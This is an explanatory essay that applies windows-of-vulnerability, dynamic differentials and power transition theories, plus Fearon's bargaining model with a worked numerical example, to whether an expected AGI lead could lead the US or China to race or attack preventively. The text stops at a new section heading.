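# Would an Expected AGI Advantage Lead States to Race or Attack? Windows of Vulnerability and Power Transition Theory

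## Expected power shifts and the prospect of AGI

In international relations, a power shift is a change in the relative strength of two states. Several theories of war hold that leaders respond to expected shifts as well as to the current balance of power, so a state that faces no immediate threat may arm, or even attack, because it fears a future one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A government that expected a rival to build AGI first might also expect a power shift and react in the same way. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to a rival.

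A state that is safe today may expect a neighbour to be much stronger in three years. Theorists call this state "declining" and its neighbour "rising", even though the declining state is still ahead and may be growing in absolute terms. The declining state has four broad choices. It can race, by building arms, finding allies or reviving its economy to keep the gap from opening. It can attack while it still has the better forces, with a full invasion, a limited strike or covert sabotage. It can bargain, using its current leverage to settle disputes on terms the neighbour would later refuse. Or it can accept decline, as Britain did when the United States overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century.

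Germany faced a roughly similar timeline in 1914. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy describes German military leaders who were confident that they could win a war against Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might be unable to win a two-front war against Russia and France. They concluded that it was better to fight now than later. A state in this position fears that it will lose bargaining leverage, that its rival will demand more, and that war may come anyway on worse terms.

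The other choices also have drawbacks. A race is expensive, and the neighbour may win it. A bargain faces what theorists call the commitment problem. A rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, because nobody will be able to enforce the promise once it has that strength. Acceptance is tolerable only if the neighbour turns out to want little. Attack would be a preventive war, which Bismarck compared to "suicide for fear of death".

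A power transition, in which a challenger overtakes the dominant state, is the extreme case, but smaller shifts can be enough to prompt a preventive attack. Levy points to thresholds, especially the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, for example, although Iraq was nowhere near overtaking it in overall strength. The expected arrival of AGI looks more like such a threshold than like the slow divergence of two economies, which is one reason writers on AI have returned to the older literature.

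### Preventive and preemptive action

A state acts preventively when it uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even though no attack by the rival is imminent. It attacks preemptively when it believes the rival is about to strike. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the two by motive. The preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventer wants to fight sooner rather than later. Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, when Arab armies were gathering on its borders, is the standard example of preemption and nearly the only clear one in a century. Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor was preventive.

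A government considering preemption can count forces that already exist, and the hard part is judging whether the enemy intends to use them imminently. For prevention, it has to forecast forces that do not exist yet, and it tends to judge the rival's intentions from general beliefs about its regime or leaders. According to RAND, international law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually rejects a preventive one. Politicians have blurred the distinction, notably when the Bush administration described the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preemption, though Iraq was not about to attack.

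An attack on a rival's AI laboratory or data centre would nearly always be preventive, because it would aim to stop a future capability. It could still be urgent. Before the 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor, Israeli leaders believed that they could stop a distant threat only by acting at once. A government might come to believe the same about an AI project that it expected to be unable to stop after a certain date.

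Strategists also describe power shifts in terms of windows. A window of opportunity is a period in which a state holds an advantage that it expects to lose. A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state is, or expects to be, weaker than a rival that could exploit the weakness. A single power shift opens both. In the example above, the declining state has a window of opportunity for the next three years, while it is ahead, and a window of vulnerability after that, once it is behind. The rising neighbour is in most danger during those first three years, when an attack could still stop its growth, so it has good reason to avoid a fight for now and perhaps to hide what it is doing.

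### AGI and the terms around it

Definitions of AGI vary more than the short one above suggests. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) sort them by whether the system must match people at AI research, science in general, all cognitive work, or all work, including physical work. They think AI might pass these milestones in that order, and expect experts to keep disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived until very late in the sequence. Governments could disagree in the same way, and one might be convinced that a rival has built AGI when the rival is convinced it has not.

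Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. How soon it would follow AGI depends largely on whether there is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems help engineers build better AI systems, which then help more with building the next ones. The paper suggests that the early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

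How much a small lead matters depends on the speed of that loop. Negele and colleagues cite a theoretical estimate of a 40 percent chance that automating AI research could compress three years of progress into four months. If that happened only in the leading country, a rival four months behind would trail by what used to be three years of work. If progress stayed gradual, a four-month lead would matter about as much as it does today.

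The largest imagined lead is a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that no rival could stop its holder from getting its way. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a stricter definition, in which the holder prevails across every form of power and can keep doing so indefinitely. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the holder would have to overcome the rival's second-strike capability (the nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate), at least enough that the expected damage was no longer disastrous. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that this will be possible, but that adversaries may act on the fear of it anyway.

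### Why expectations matter

That last point depends on the difference between AI's present military benefit, which is what it adds to a state's forces now, and its expected advantage, which is what leaders believe it will add later. A preventive motive comes from the expected advantage. A government convinced that AI would add a great deal in ten years could want to act even if AI had so far added almost nothing to either side's forces. Conversely, there might be nothing to prevent if AI had already improved both sides' forces equally.

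In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller, the RAND study's first author, argued that for deterrence and stability, the actual pace and effects of AGI matter less than what decision-makers believe about them. He held this view even though he did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years after that to integrate it widely. In the same volume, James Fearon explains that such a delay is likely because new ideas require engineering, production and training before they can be used in the field.

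Slow military adoption of AGI does not remove the incentive to race or attack early. Suppose a government expects its rival to reach AGI in 2030 but to need until 2035 to build the results into its forces. If the government also believes that after 2030 the rival will improve too fast to catch, or will guard its systems too well to sabotage, it has an incentive to race or attack before 2030, at least five years before any new weapon appears.

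But the delay weakens the incentive to attack, because it gives the declining state five years to try fast following, or catching up soon after a leader by copying, espionage or parallel research. Levy argues that a rapid power shift is more dangerous partly because it leaves no time for such alternatives. He also notes that elected leaders face the political consequences of a war they start now but can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors, which makes it easier to put off dealing with a threat expected in 2035. A state therefore has a case for attacking early only if it believes both that the power shift will be large and that its chance to act will close soon.

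Patell and Guest argue that America's adversaries might be unsure about three things: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to threaten their survival. If leaders thought each was 50% likely, given that the ones before it were true, they would put the chance of the worst outcome at one in eight. Some governments would accept that risk rather than start a war with a nuclear power. But one in eight is a high chance of losing one's state, and a government that believed the estimate would probably at least race.

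Leaders can badly misjudge how the balance of power will shift. RAND points out that German leaders in 1914 overestimated how fast Russia was developing, and they acted on that estimate. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Van Evera judges windows to be "common in perception, rare in reality". On that view, evidence of what governments expect AGI to do to military power bears more directly on whether anyone attacks than evidence of what AGI will do to it.

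### The United States and China

The main rivals are the United States and China, both nuclear-armed. As of late 2026, American companies build the most capable AI models, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. The gap was four to seven months in a UK AI Security Institute study reported by NDTV, and about eight months in a US government test described in The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. If this lead is expected to last until AGI, China is the declining state, although writers on power transition more often treat it as the rising one. But the United States can expect to lose a lead of only months, and if the first country to reach AGI expected others to follow soon, it would have a window of opportunity of its own. Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely overall, but think a state is more likely to fight to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one.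 It is also unclear whether both countries are pursuing the same goal. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use.

### Five positions and three disputed questions

Writers who take the prospect seriously disagree about how dangerous it is and how states should respond. Their arguments fall into five positions, some of which are compatible.

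- The danger is real. A state that believed a rival was about to gain overwhelming power could see attack or sabotage as the lesser evil, even at some risk of nuclear war.
- The danger is overstated. Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, so falling behind would be survivable and an attack to avoid it would make little sense.
- States should race. A US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project in 2024, and Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could be stabilising because it would shorten the period in which neither side knows what the other has.
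- States should deter rival projects by threatening sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM: each side holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the other to disable the project.
- States should reassure and build resilience. The leader would show that it does not mean to threaten its rivals' survival, and each side would make its own forces and infrastructure hard enough to damage that an attack, or a rival's lead, mattered less.

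Much of the disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is how often states used force when a rival was close to getting nuclear weapons, the nearest precedent for an expected leap in power, and why they usually held back. The second is whether a government could see a rival's lead coming in time to act, and whether anything it did would stop the rival for long. The third is what leaders in Washington and Beijing believe about AGI, and whether they have acted as if a window of vulnerability were opening.

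## Three theories of why expected decline leads to war

Political scientists agree more on whether shifting power is dangerous than on which state creates the danger. In the broadest theory, any state that expects to weaken has reasons to fight early, take risks or rush its diplomacy. A narrower theory attributes the largest wars to the strongest military power, when it foresees a steep decline that it cannot reverse. Power transition theory instead attributes war to the rising state, which fights for a larger share of an international order that others built. The theories therefore differ on whether a government should fear the leader or the follower in a race to AGI.

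### Windows and the damage they do to diplomacy

In *Causes of War* (1999), Stephen Van Evera hypothesizes that "war is more likely when the relative power of states fluctuates sharply." He counts nine major wars since 1756 that arguably grew out of such shifts, or out of false beliefs in them. A rising state wants to delay any fight, so it has good reason to make concessions. These ought to help keep the peace, but Van Evera argues that power shifts also damage diplomacy, so the concessions may come too late or fail to convince.

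The commitment problem makes agreements less valuable. Arab leaders in the 1930s, for example, feared that the Zionists would abandon any settlement once the Jewish population of Palestine had grown. James Fearon modeled the problem formally in 1995.

A closing window also sets a deadline. In 1939 Stalin wanted bases in Finland before Germany turned east, and Soviet forces attacked before the Finns understood that refusal meant war. Van Evera thinks that with more time Finland would probably have conceded enough to avoid war. He contrasts this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments had almost two weeks. For the first three days most American policymakers favoured an air attack on the Soviet missiles. It was the fourth day before anyone worked out the naval quarantine that President Kennedy eventually chose.

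Declining states also take more risks, because doing nothing looks worse than it used to. In 1953 a presidential study group argued that time was working against the United States and proposed a more aggressive strategy, while admitting that it carried "a substantial risk of general war". Some officials go further and treat a crisis as a test of the rival's intentions. They reason that a rival willing to fight over a small matter today would have fought later anyway, and that it is better to find out while their own state is still strong. German officials argued this way about Russia in 1914, and Japanese officials about the United States in 1941.

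The rising state has a reason to mislead. Hitler spent his first years in power promising peace while Germany rearmed, and Joseph Goebbels, his propaganda minister, later said that France should have attacked during that time. Such concealment delays the coalition that might have deterred the rising state, and it can also hide grievances that the two sides might have settled.

The size of a window depends on how far relative strength shifts and how easy conquest is. Suppose a state goes from having half as many forces as its rival to having twice as many. If an attacker can win with slightly less than a two-to-one advantage, the state was open to conquest before the shift and can conquer its rival after it. If an attacker needs three to one, neither side can conquer the other before or after the shift, so there is no window.

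Van Evera thinks leaders often act on windows that are unreal or too small to exploit. He lists ten, including France's in 1792 and 1870, the Confederacy's in 1861 and Germany's in 1914. He contrasts them with three preventive wars that succeeded: Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, Israel's on Egypt in 1967 and the American-led war on Iraq in 1991. These cases are not a random sample, but the imbalance is large, and it means that a theory about the effects of windows mostly describes what happens when leaders misjudge them.

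He tests the argument on Japan in 1940 and 1941, Germany from 1933 to 1945, and the United States from 1950 to 1954. He does not test his main prediction, that wars are more common where windows are larger, because measuring windows across history would take enormous effort. Instead he checks whether leaders who saw a window behaved as the theory predicts and gave the reasons it predicts. He also chose the German and Japanese cases partly because their windows looked so large. The tests can therefore show what leaders do once they believe there is a window, but not how often a power shift leads to war.

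### Japan in 1941

In 1941 Japan had a short-lived naval advantage in the Pacific. It had begun a secret build-up in 1937, and the United States had responded in earnest only after May 1940. Japanese leaders knew that American shipbuilding would end their lead between 1942 and 1944. Germany had defeated or pinned down the European powers with colonies in South-East Asia, and its invasion of the Soviet Union in June reduced the danger to Japan from the north. In July the United States imposed an oil embargo. Japan's stocks would last two years at most, after which its navy would be helpless.

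That deadline dominated the decision. In early September the Liaison Conference, where Japan's military and civilian leaders set policy, gave itself until 10 October to decide whether to go to war. It missed the date, but later in October the army chief of staff refused to spend four or five days on further study. When two ministers asked for one extra day, Prime Minister Hideki Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. As far as Van Evera can tell, the conference never seriously studied whether Japan could win a war against the United States, which had ten times Japan's industrial power.

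Fumimaro Konoye, Tojo's predecessor, thought in mid-October that a compromise with Washington was possible, but Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange. He had warned in September that the Americans would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. Van Evera suggests that a delay until the spring of 1942 might have prevented the war, because Japan's plan assumed a German victory, which looked doubtful by then.

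The embargo left Japan with less oil for fighting, but it also meant that fighting would become hopeless after a certain date. A state that tries to hold a rival back can therefore create a window in which the rival has a reason to attack before it is too late.

The other two tests give more mixed support. Hitler's ideology directed him east, towards the Soviet Union, and Van Evera argues that windows explain why he also fought in the west. In 1933, Britain and France together outspent Germany on defence by about two to one. By 1937–38, Germany was outspending them by about the same ratio. As the balance changed, Hitler moved from promises of peace to threats, and then to war.

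The American case did not end in war. US defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, which bought a superiority over the Soviet Union that officials expected to lose. They had been cautious while they felt weak, but they adopted tougher plans for Berlin, Korea and Indochina as American strength grew. In September 1953 Eisenhower briefly wondered whether duty to future generations required the United States to start a war at the best available moment, but he did not pursue the idea.

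Van Evera counts this as a failed prediction. He explains that officials expected superiority to fade only to parity and thought a war would be very destructive. Soviet policy had also softened after Stalin's death. The case suggests that a moderate window makes a state more willing to risk war without making it choose war.

### Copeland on strong states that foresee decline

Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) tries to explain only the largest wars, those that threaten the whole system of states. Copeland assumes that governments are rational, want security and cannot be sure what others will want in future. He argues that, under these assumptions, the state most likely to start a major war is the one with the strongest armed forces and declining prospects. He calls this dynamic differentials theory, where a "dynamic differential" is the combination of present military strength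 and expected trend.

In Copeland's theory, the number of great powers affects how strong a declining state must be to start a major war. In a multipolar system, which has three or more, an attacker may face a coalition, so Copeland expects a major war only if the declining state has a significant military advantage. In a bipolar system, which has two, the defender has no other great power to turn to, so a declining state can attack when it is only about equal to its rival, and sometimes even when it is weaker. His examples are Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs, all pairs of roughly equal powers that went to war.

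Decline also has to look deep and inevitable. A state that expects to decline only slightly, or believes that reform could restore its position, has better options than a general war. Even a tough policy short of war can set off a spiral into a war that neither side wanted. Copeland therefore expects leaders to weigh the danger of declining against the danger of such a spiral, and to take extreme measures only when decline looks very bad.

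To judge how bad it looks, he separates military power from economic power and from potential power, meaning the people, land and other resources a state could later turn into economic strength. A state with superior forces but a smaller economy and fewer resources than its rival is in the worst position, because it can win now but cannot keep up in a long arms race. If it also had the larger economy, it could respond to a temporary military setback by spending more.

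### Germany in 1914

Germany before the First World War fits this description closely. By one estimate Copeland cites, its military power nearly equalled that of Britain, France and Russia combined. But Russia had far more people and land, the resources that would decide the balance of power later.

Germany's leaders described their position in much the same way. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said during the July crisis that Germany would never again be able to strike so well, because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies. In early 1918 Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, who had been chancellor in 1914, conceded that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense".

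It is less clear how far Germany chose the war. Copeland argues that Germany started it once its leaders saw that the country was declining. On Van Evera's reading, Bethmann-Hollweg thought the window was too small to justify a deliberate war against Russia, France and Britain, but large enough to justify crushing Serbia at the risk of one. Van Evera's reading is more worrying for other cases, because it means that a government can bring about a great war without deciding that it wants one.

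Russia's fear of a German attack then made the crisis harder to stop. Russian generals knew that German leaders were considering going to war before Russia completed its arms programme, and they saw this as a reason to mobilise early. On 30 July 1914 Moltke argued that it was too dangerous for Germany to keep talking while Russia prepared. Germany's fear of a stronger Russia in 1917 had led both countries to worry about falling even days behind in preparing for war.

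### Power transition theory and its test

A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler tested it in *The War Ledger* (1980). *The War Ledger* describes the world's states as a pyramid, with the dominant nation at the top and the other great powers just below it. The dominant nation and its supporters receive most of the benefits of the international order. States that became powerful after the order took shape had no part in creating it and get only a small share of the benefits.

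These latecomers are the likely challengers. They have grown fast, expect to keep growing, and believe they could soon match or pass the dominant nation. Dissatisfaction is essential to the argument, because a rising state content with the existing order has little reason to fight for a new one. Power transition theorists usually argue that the United States overtook Britain without a war because it was content with the existing order.

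Organski and Kugler argue that a large gap in power keeps the peace and that the weaker side is more likely to attack. This contradicts the older idea of a balance of power, which holds that equality keeps the peace and the stronger side is the likely attacker. They also think that a nation's power comes mainly from its population, its economic productivity and its government's ability to draw on both. If that is right, a dominant nation cannot do much about a challenger by making new alliances.

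Their test used the largest great-power wars for which they had adequate data: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. They compared the gross national products of pairs of leading states over periods of roughly twenty years. Twenty of these cases involved contenders for the top position. In ten of the twenty, neither state was overtaking the other, and none of those ended in war, even though the two states were about equal in six of them. In the other ten, one state was overtaking the other, and five ended in war.

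In that small sample, overtaking looks close to necessary for a war among the most powerful states, but it led to war only half the time. The cases are also not fully independent, because a single world war involves several pairs of states. And the test covers a small part of the historical record. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) counts 119 wars between 1495 and 1975 that involved at least one great power, of which 64 had a great power on each side.

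The timing of the world wars is also a problem for the theory. By Organski and Kugler's own figures, Germany had clearly passed Britain by 1913 and had a significant advantage over it by 1939. Both wars therefore began after the challenger had overtaken the dominant state, later than the theory led them to expect. The wars come before the overtaking only if one counts each side's allies. Copeland replies that anyone who makes this adjustment abandons most of the argument, because they accept that Germany was much stronger than any single opponent when it fought.

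Organski and Kugler also found in *The War Ledger* that the losers of major wars made up their losses in less than two decades and ended up roughly where they would have been without a war. If they are right, even a successful preventive war against a large country mostly delays its rise.

### Who attacks, and whether equality is safe

Copeland's main objection to power transition theory is that a rising state has no reason to attack while it is rising. If it waits, it will face a relatively weaker opponent and can more easily get what it wants, whether that is security or status. He adds that the declining great power brought on seven major wars before 1900, and that in both world wars German leaders held off until they saw Germany as declining.

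Rising states do sometimes cause trouble before they peak. Van Evera cites Robert Gilpin's point that they come to believe their new strength entitles them to higher status and a wider sphere of influence. The older powers often refuse, partly because they fear one concession will lead to demands for more. This explains why disputes multiply as a challenger grows, but it doesn't explain as well why the challenger would settle them by general war when it could wait.

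The theories disagree partly because they compare different rivals. In 1914 Germany was rising relative to Britain but expected to decline relative to Russia. Organski and Kugler can therefore describe it as a challenger to the dominant nation, while Copeland can describe it as the dominant military power about to lose its lead. Nearly all the German statements quoted above are about Russia, which favours Copeland's account of the motive.

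The three theories differ on whether equality of power is safe. Power transition theory holds that it is dangerous, especially when a dissatisfied state is about to pull ahead. Copeland argues that equality restrains a declining state when there are several great powers but does little to restrain it when there are only two. Van Evera thinks the overall distribution of power explains little by itself. He puts more weight on which way power is shifting, whether conquest is easy and whether one side would gain by moving first.

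The two sharpest theories both imply that rough equality between two great powers, such as the United States and China, is dangerous, but they differ on which of the two would start the war.

### Do declining states usually attack?

Some state is always declining relative to another, but most declining states do not start wars. Richard Ned Lebow's *Windows of Opportunity* (1984) is somewhat sceptical that states attack because they have a temporary advantage. Germany, for example, did not attack in 1905, although it had a better opportunity then than in 1914 because Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution.

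*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) also finds that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, and links the difference to the type of government. According to the article, declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Whether the claim about democracies holds depends on which wars count as preventive. RAND classes the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 as preventive, and Van Evera finds preventive motives in Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956. But in neither war did a declining dominant power attack the challenger that was overtaking it, which is the situation the article is about. The pattern may hold for that situation, though very few democracies have ever been in it.

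Van Evera answers this kind of objection by noting that wars almost never have a single cause, so a factor can matter even if it is not enough to cause a war alone. Declining states can also be dangerous without attacking. He cites Lebow's own earlier study of international crises, which found that expected decline was a major motive for the states that started several of them. Together, the two writers support the modest claim that decline often makes governments more willing to provoke a crisis, but much less often makes them decide on war.

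Jack Levy raises a different problem, which is how to identify a preventive war. Leaders usually have several reasons for fighting, so he prefers to treat prevention as a motive that may be present in many wars, and he is careful about calling any war "preventive". In 1956, for example, Egypt's large arms deal with Czechoslovakia gave Israel a preventive motive, but Israel also had a rare chance to fight alongside Britain and France. Levy limits the term "prevention" to military responses to an adverse shift in relative military power. Van Evera also counts passing diplomatic opportunities as windows, such as the American chance to fight Britain in 1812 while Britain was also fighting Napoleon. This broader definition probably helps explain why he found preventive motives in most of the wars he surveyed.

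Leaders may also talk about windows to persuade other people. Van Evera says Hitler relied largely on such arguments to win over sceptical generals in 1939, so those speeches are poor evidence of why Hitler himself wanted a war. Changes in a government's behaviour as the balance shifts are better evidence. By that measure, Japan in 1941 and the United States in the early 1950s support the theory more strongly than the list of quotations does.

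David Edelstein's *Over the Horizon* (2017) argues that many declining states wait because their leaders weigh benefits available now against a distant and uncertain threat. Since they cannot know what a rising state will want in twenty years, they often trade and cooperate with it, even when this helps it to rise. Rivalry sharpens once they pay more attention to the long term. This fits most slow economic transitions, but it gives less reason to expect states to wait in the case of AGI. A leader who expected a rival to reach AGI in three years could not treat the threat as distant, but would still be uncertain about what the rival wanted.

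Michael Beckley questions the other half of the standard picture, in which rising states wait patiently. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that rising powers become most aggressive when a long period of fast growth slows down. By then they have large ambitions and begin to fear they are losing the chance to achieve them. This argument is largely compatible with Copeland's, and it explains how a rising power comes to meet Copeland's conditions.

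The argument applies to China. RealClearWorld's *China, Russia and the Logic of Preventive War* (2022) forecasts that both countries will decline over the coming decade, while America's share of the world economy has stayed at about 25 percent. But a government going through a slowdown may not see it as permanent. Chinese leaders would have a reason to wait and invest if they thought AI could restore growth, but another reason to fear decline if they thought it would mainly strengthen the United States.

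### What the theories predict for an AI leader and follower

If governments expect AI to shift the balance of power, the theories' predictions depend heavily on whether the gap in AI is growing or shrinking.

| | The AI leader is pulling away | The AI follower is catching up |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | The follower has reason to attack, take risks or hurry a settlement. The leader has reason to avoid a fight and hide its progress. | The leader has reason to use its advantage before it fades. The follower has reason to keep quiet. |
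| Dynamic differentials | The follower may start a major war if it is roughly equal in military power and sees its decline as deep and inevitable. | The leader may do so on the same conditions. |
| Power transition | War becomes less likely as the gap in overall power grows. | War becomes more likely near equality, and a dissatisfied follower is the likely attacker. |

Suppose first that the United States widens its lead over China. Power transition theory implies that this is close to the safest outcome, since China would lose any prospect of overtaking. Under Copeland's theory, it could be the most dangerous. If the world now has only two great powers, China could consider war even while weaker than the United States, but only if it believed its decline was both deep and irreversible.

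China's large population and economy count against that belief. A country with so much potential power could see a gap of several months in AI as a setback it would recover from, especially if it could still copy the leader's advances quickly. Chinese leaders would be more likely to hold the belief if they expected an intelligence explosion that would put the United States permanently out of reach. On this theory, a forecast of very fast AI progress is more dangerous than a forecast of AGI alone.

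Now suppose that the United States reaches AGI first and expects China to follow soon. Burdette and Demelash consider this the more likely path to war, and both of the theories that focus on declining states can explain why. The United States would be strong and would know roughly when it would lose its advantage. But it was in a similar position in the early 1950s, when its leaders expected superiority to give way to parity and accepted this. A state with the only AGI could make the same choice if it expected a second AGI to produce equality, but it would have a stronger motive to act if it expected to be overtaken.

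As in the three-to-one example, an AI lead opens a window only if it would let the leader conquer or disarm the other side, or if governments believe it would. A lead that doubled the leader's economic growth but left both countries unconquerable might cause a lot of resentment but give neither side much to gain from an early war.

A declining state must also judge how likely its rival is to attack later. RAND treats the certainty of that threat and the advantage of striking first as the two main variables in the decision. A government may learn something about a rival's future strength from an AGI forecast, but it learns little about the rival's intentions. The political damage from striking first can also outweigh the military advantage, as it did when Israel decided not to strike Egypt first in October 1973.

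Like the 1941 oil embargo on Japan, restrictions on the sale of advanced chips may convince a follower that waiting will only make it weaker. But Japanese leaders could work out when their navy would run out of oil, whereas chips keep working after the supply of new ones ends. A follower cut off from new chips would fall behind gradually, without a fixed date on which its AI projects had to stop, and so would feel less pressure to decide within days or weeks.

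If Van Evera is right, a race to AGI would probably do other kinds of damage even if nobody attacked. Two rival governments might hide their progress, cut negotiations short and refuse an AI agreement that both would have preferred, because each expected the other to abandon it after pulling ahead.

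## The bargaining model of preventive war, with a worked example

Expected decline gives a state a motive for war, but it does not explain why the two sides fail to make a deal. Fighting harms both, so if they can foresee roughly how a war would end, they should both prefer to settle on similar terms in advance. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) attributes preventive war between rational governments to a commitment problem, in which the rising state cannot bind itself today to be generous once it is strong. Fearon's model specifies how large a power shift must be, relative to the losses from fighting, before no deal can hold.

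### The deal both sides should prefer

Fearon imagines two players who can either agree on how to split $100 or fight over it. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20). Both do better under any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69. Fearon calls the set of such deals the bargaining range.

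More generally, suppose that state A would win a war with probability p, and that war would cost A and B the equivalent of shares a and b of what they are contesting. A prefers any share above p − a to fighting, and B prefers any deal that leaves A less than p + b. The range of deals that both prefer to war has width a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The balance of power affects who gets the better terms, but an unequal balance is no reason to fight.

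This result assumes that neither side likes gambling with its territory and power, and that they can divide what they are disputing. Fearon thinks division is usually possible in principle, because governments can add money to a deal or link one issue to another. In 1898, for example, President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

Rational states can still fail to reach a deal because each has private information about its own strength and a reason to exaggerate it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan could not persuade Russia that the Japanese army was good. Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. The commitment problem, by contrast, can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

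### How a power shift prevents a deal

In Fearon's model, the rising state makes a demand each year, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole stake forever. The stake is worth 1 a year, so holding it forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), where δ (the discount factor) is the value today of receiving 1 next year. The declining state bears a one-time cost of war, c. The rising state's chance of winning is p₁ this year and p₂ from next year on.

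1. After the shift, a war would be worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state. The rising state has no reason to offer it more than that.
2. This year, the most the rising state can offer is the whole stake, worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c].
3. Attacking now is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c.
4. The declining state attacks if the third quantity is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms reduces this to **δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²**.

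The left side is roughly the size of the power shift, and the right side depends on the cost of war. If the shift is too large relative to that cost, even giving the declining state the whole stake for a year would not keep it from attacking. The rising state would promise more in later years, since it does not want a war while it is weak, but the promise would not be credible.

In this model, the declining state attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept in peacetime. Neither side misjudges the other, and the declining state need not fear invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had great leverage over the price of oil. A government could similarly fear a rival's AGI without expecting the rival to use it in a war.

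In 1914, Russia might have wished to promise Austria-Hungary that it would hold back in the Balkans after the Russian army had grown. Fearon thinks such a deal was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

The declining state also has a commitment problem. It cannot credibly commit to fight next year rather than accept harsher terms, because both sides know that by then it will prefer to give in. If it could make that commitment, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no need to attack now.

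The condition in step 4 holds only while the declining state's value for a later war, from step 1, is positive. If that value is negative, the declining state would rather hand over the whole stake than fight, and the rising state cannot demand more than that. The declining state's later value is then zero, so it attacks only if war now is worth more than one year of the whole stake.

### A worked example

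Suppose the stake is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so holding the whole stake forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning a war now, but would have only a 0.1 chance if its rival got AGI next year. Let c be 2, meaning that war would harm the declining state as much as losing the entire stake for two years.

War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the state. War after the rival gets AGI would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so the state would give in and get zero. If AGI does not arrive next year, the state will be in the same position as now, with war worth 5, and its rival will have no reason to offer it more than that.

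Call the chance of the shift q. If the rival concedes the whole stake this year, waiting is worth

1 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × 5 + q × 0] = 5.5 − 4.5q.

Attacking is better when 5 is greater than 5.5 − 4.5q, which means when q is above 0.5/4.5, or about 11 percent.

If c is 5, war now is worth 2, and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × 2 = 2.8 − 1.8q. The state attacks if q is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44 percent. If c is 6, war now is worth 1, and waiting is worth 1.9 − 0.9q, which never falls below 1. So when c is 6 or higher, the state never gains by attacking, even if it is certain its rival will get AGI.

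Without the limit in step 4, the left side would be 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.51 and the right side would be 0.01c, so a state certain of the shift would seem to attack at any cost up to 51. That result assumes the state would have to fight a hopeless war later, when it could simply give in.

The thresholds also depend on how much the rival offers this year. When c is 2 and no shift is coming, half the stake each year is worth as much as a war, so the rival does not need to offer more. If it still offered only half when AGI was possible, waiting would be worth 5 − 4.5q, and any chance of AGI would make attacking the better choice. A state can accept a 10 percent chance of AGI without attacking only because the rival makes a large concession while the rival is still weak.

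The cost of war, c, is measured relative to the value of what the two states are contesting. The same physical destruction therefore means a lower c when the stakes are higher, so a government that thinks AGI will determine almost everything may accept a war it would refuse over a border dispute.

For simplicity, the example assumes that each side acts like one person, that both agree on the odds, and that the only choices are full war or no war. Its most important assumption is that winning the war permanently ends the threat from the rival's AGI.

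### If a strike only delays the rival

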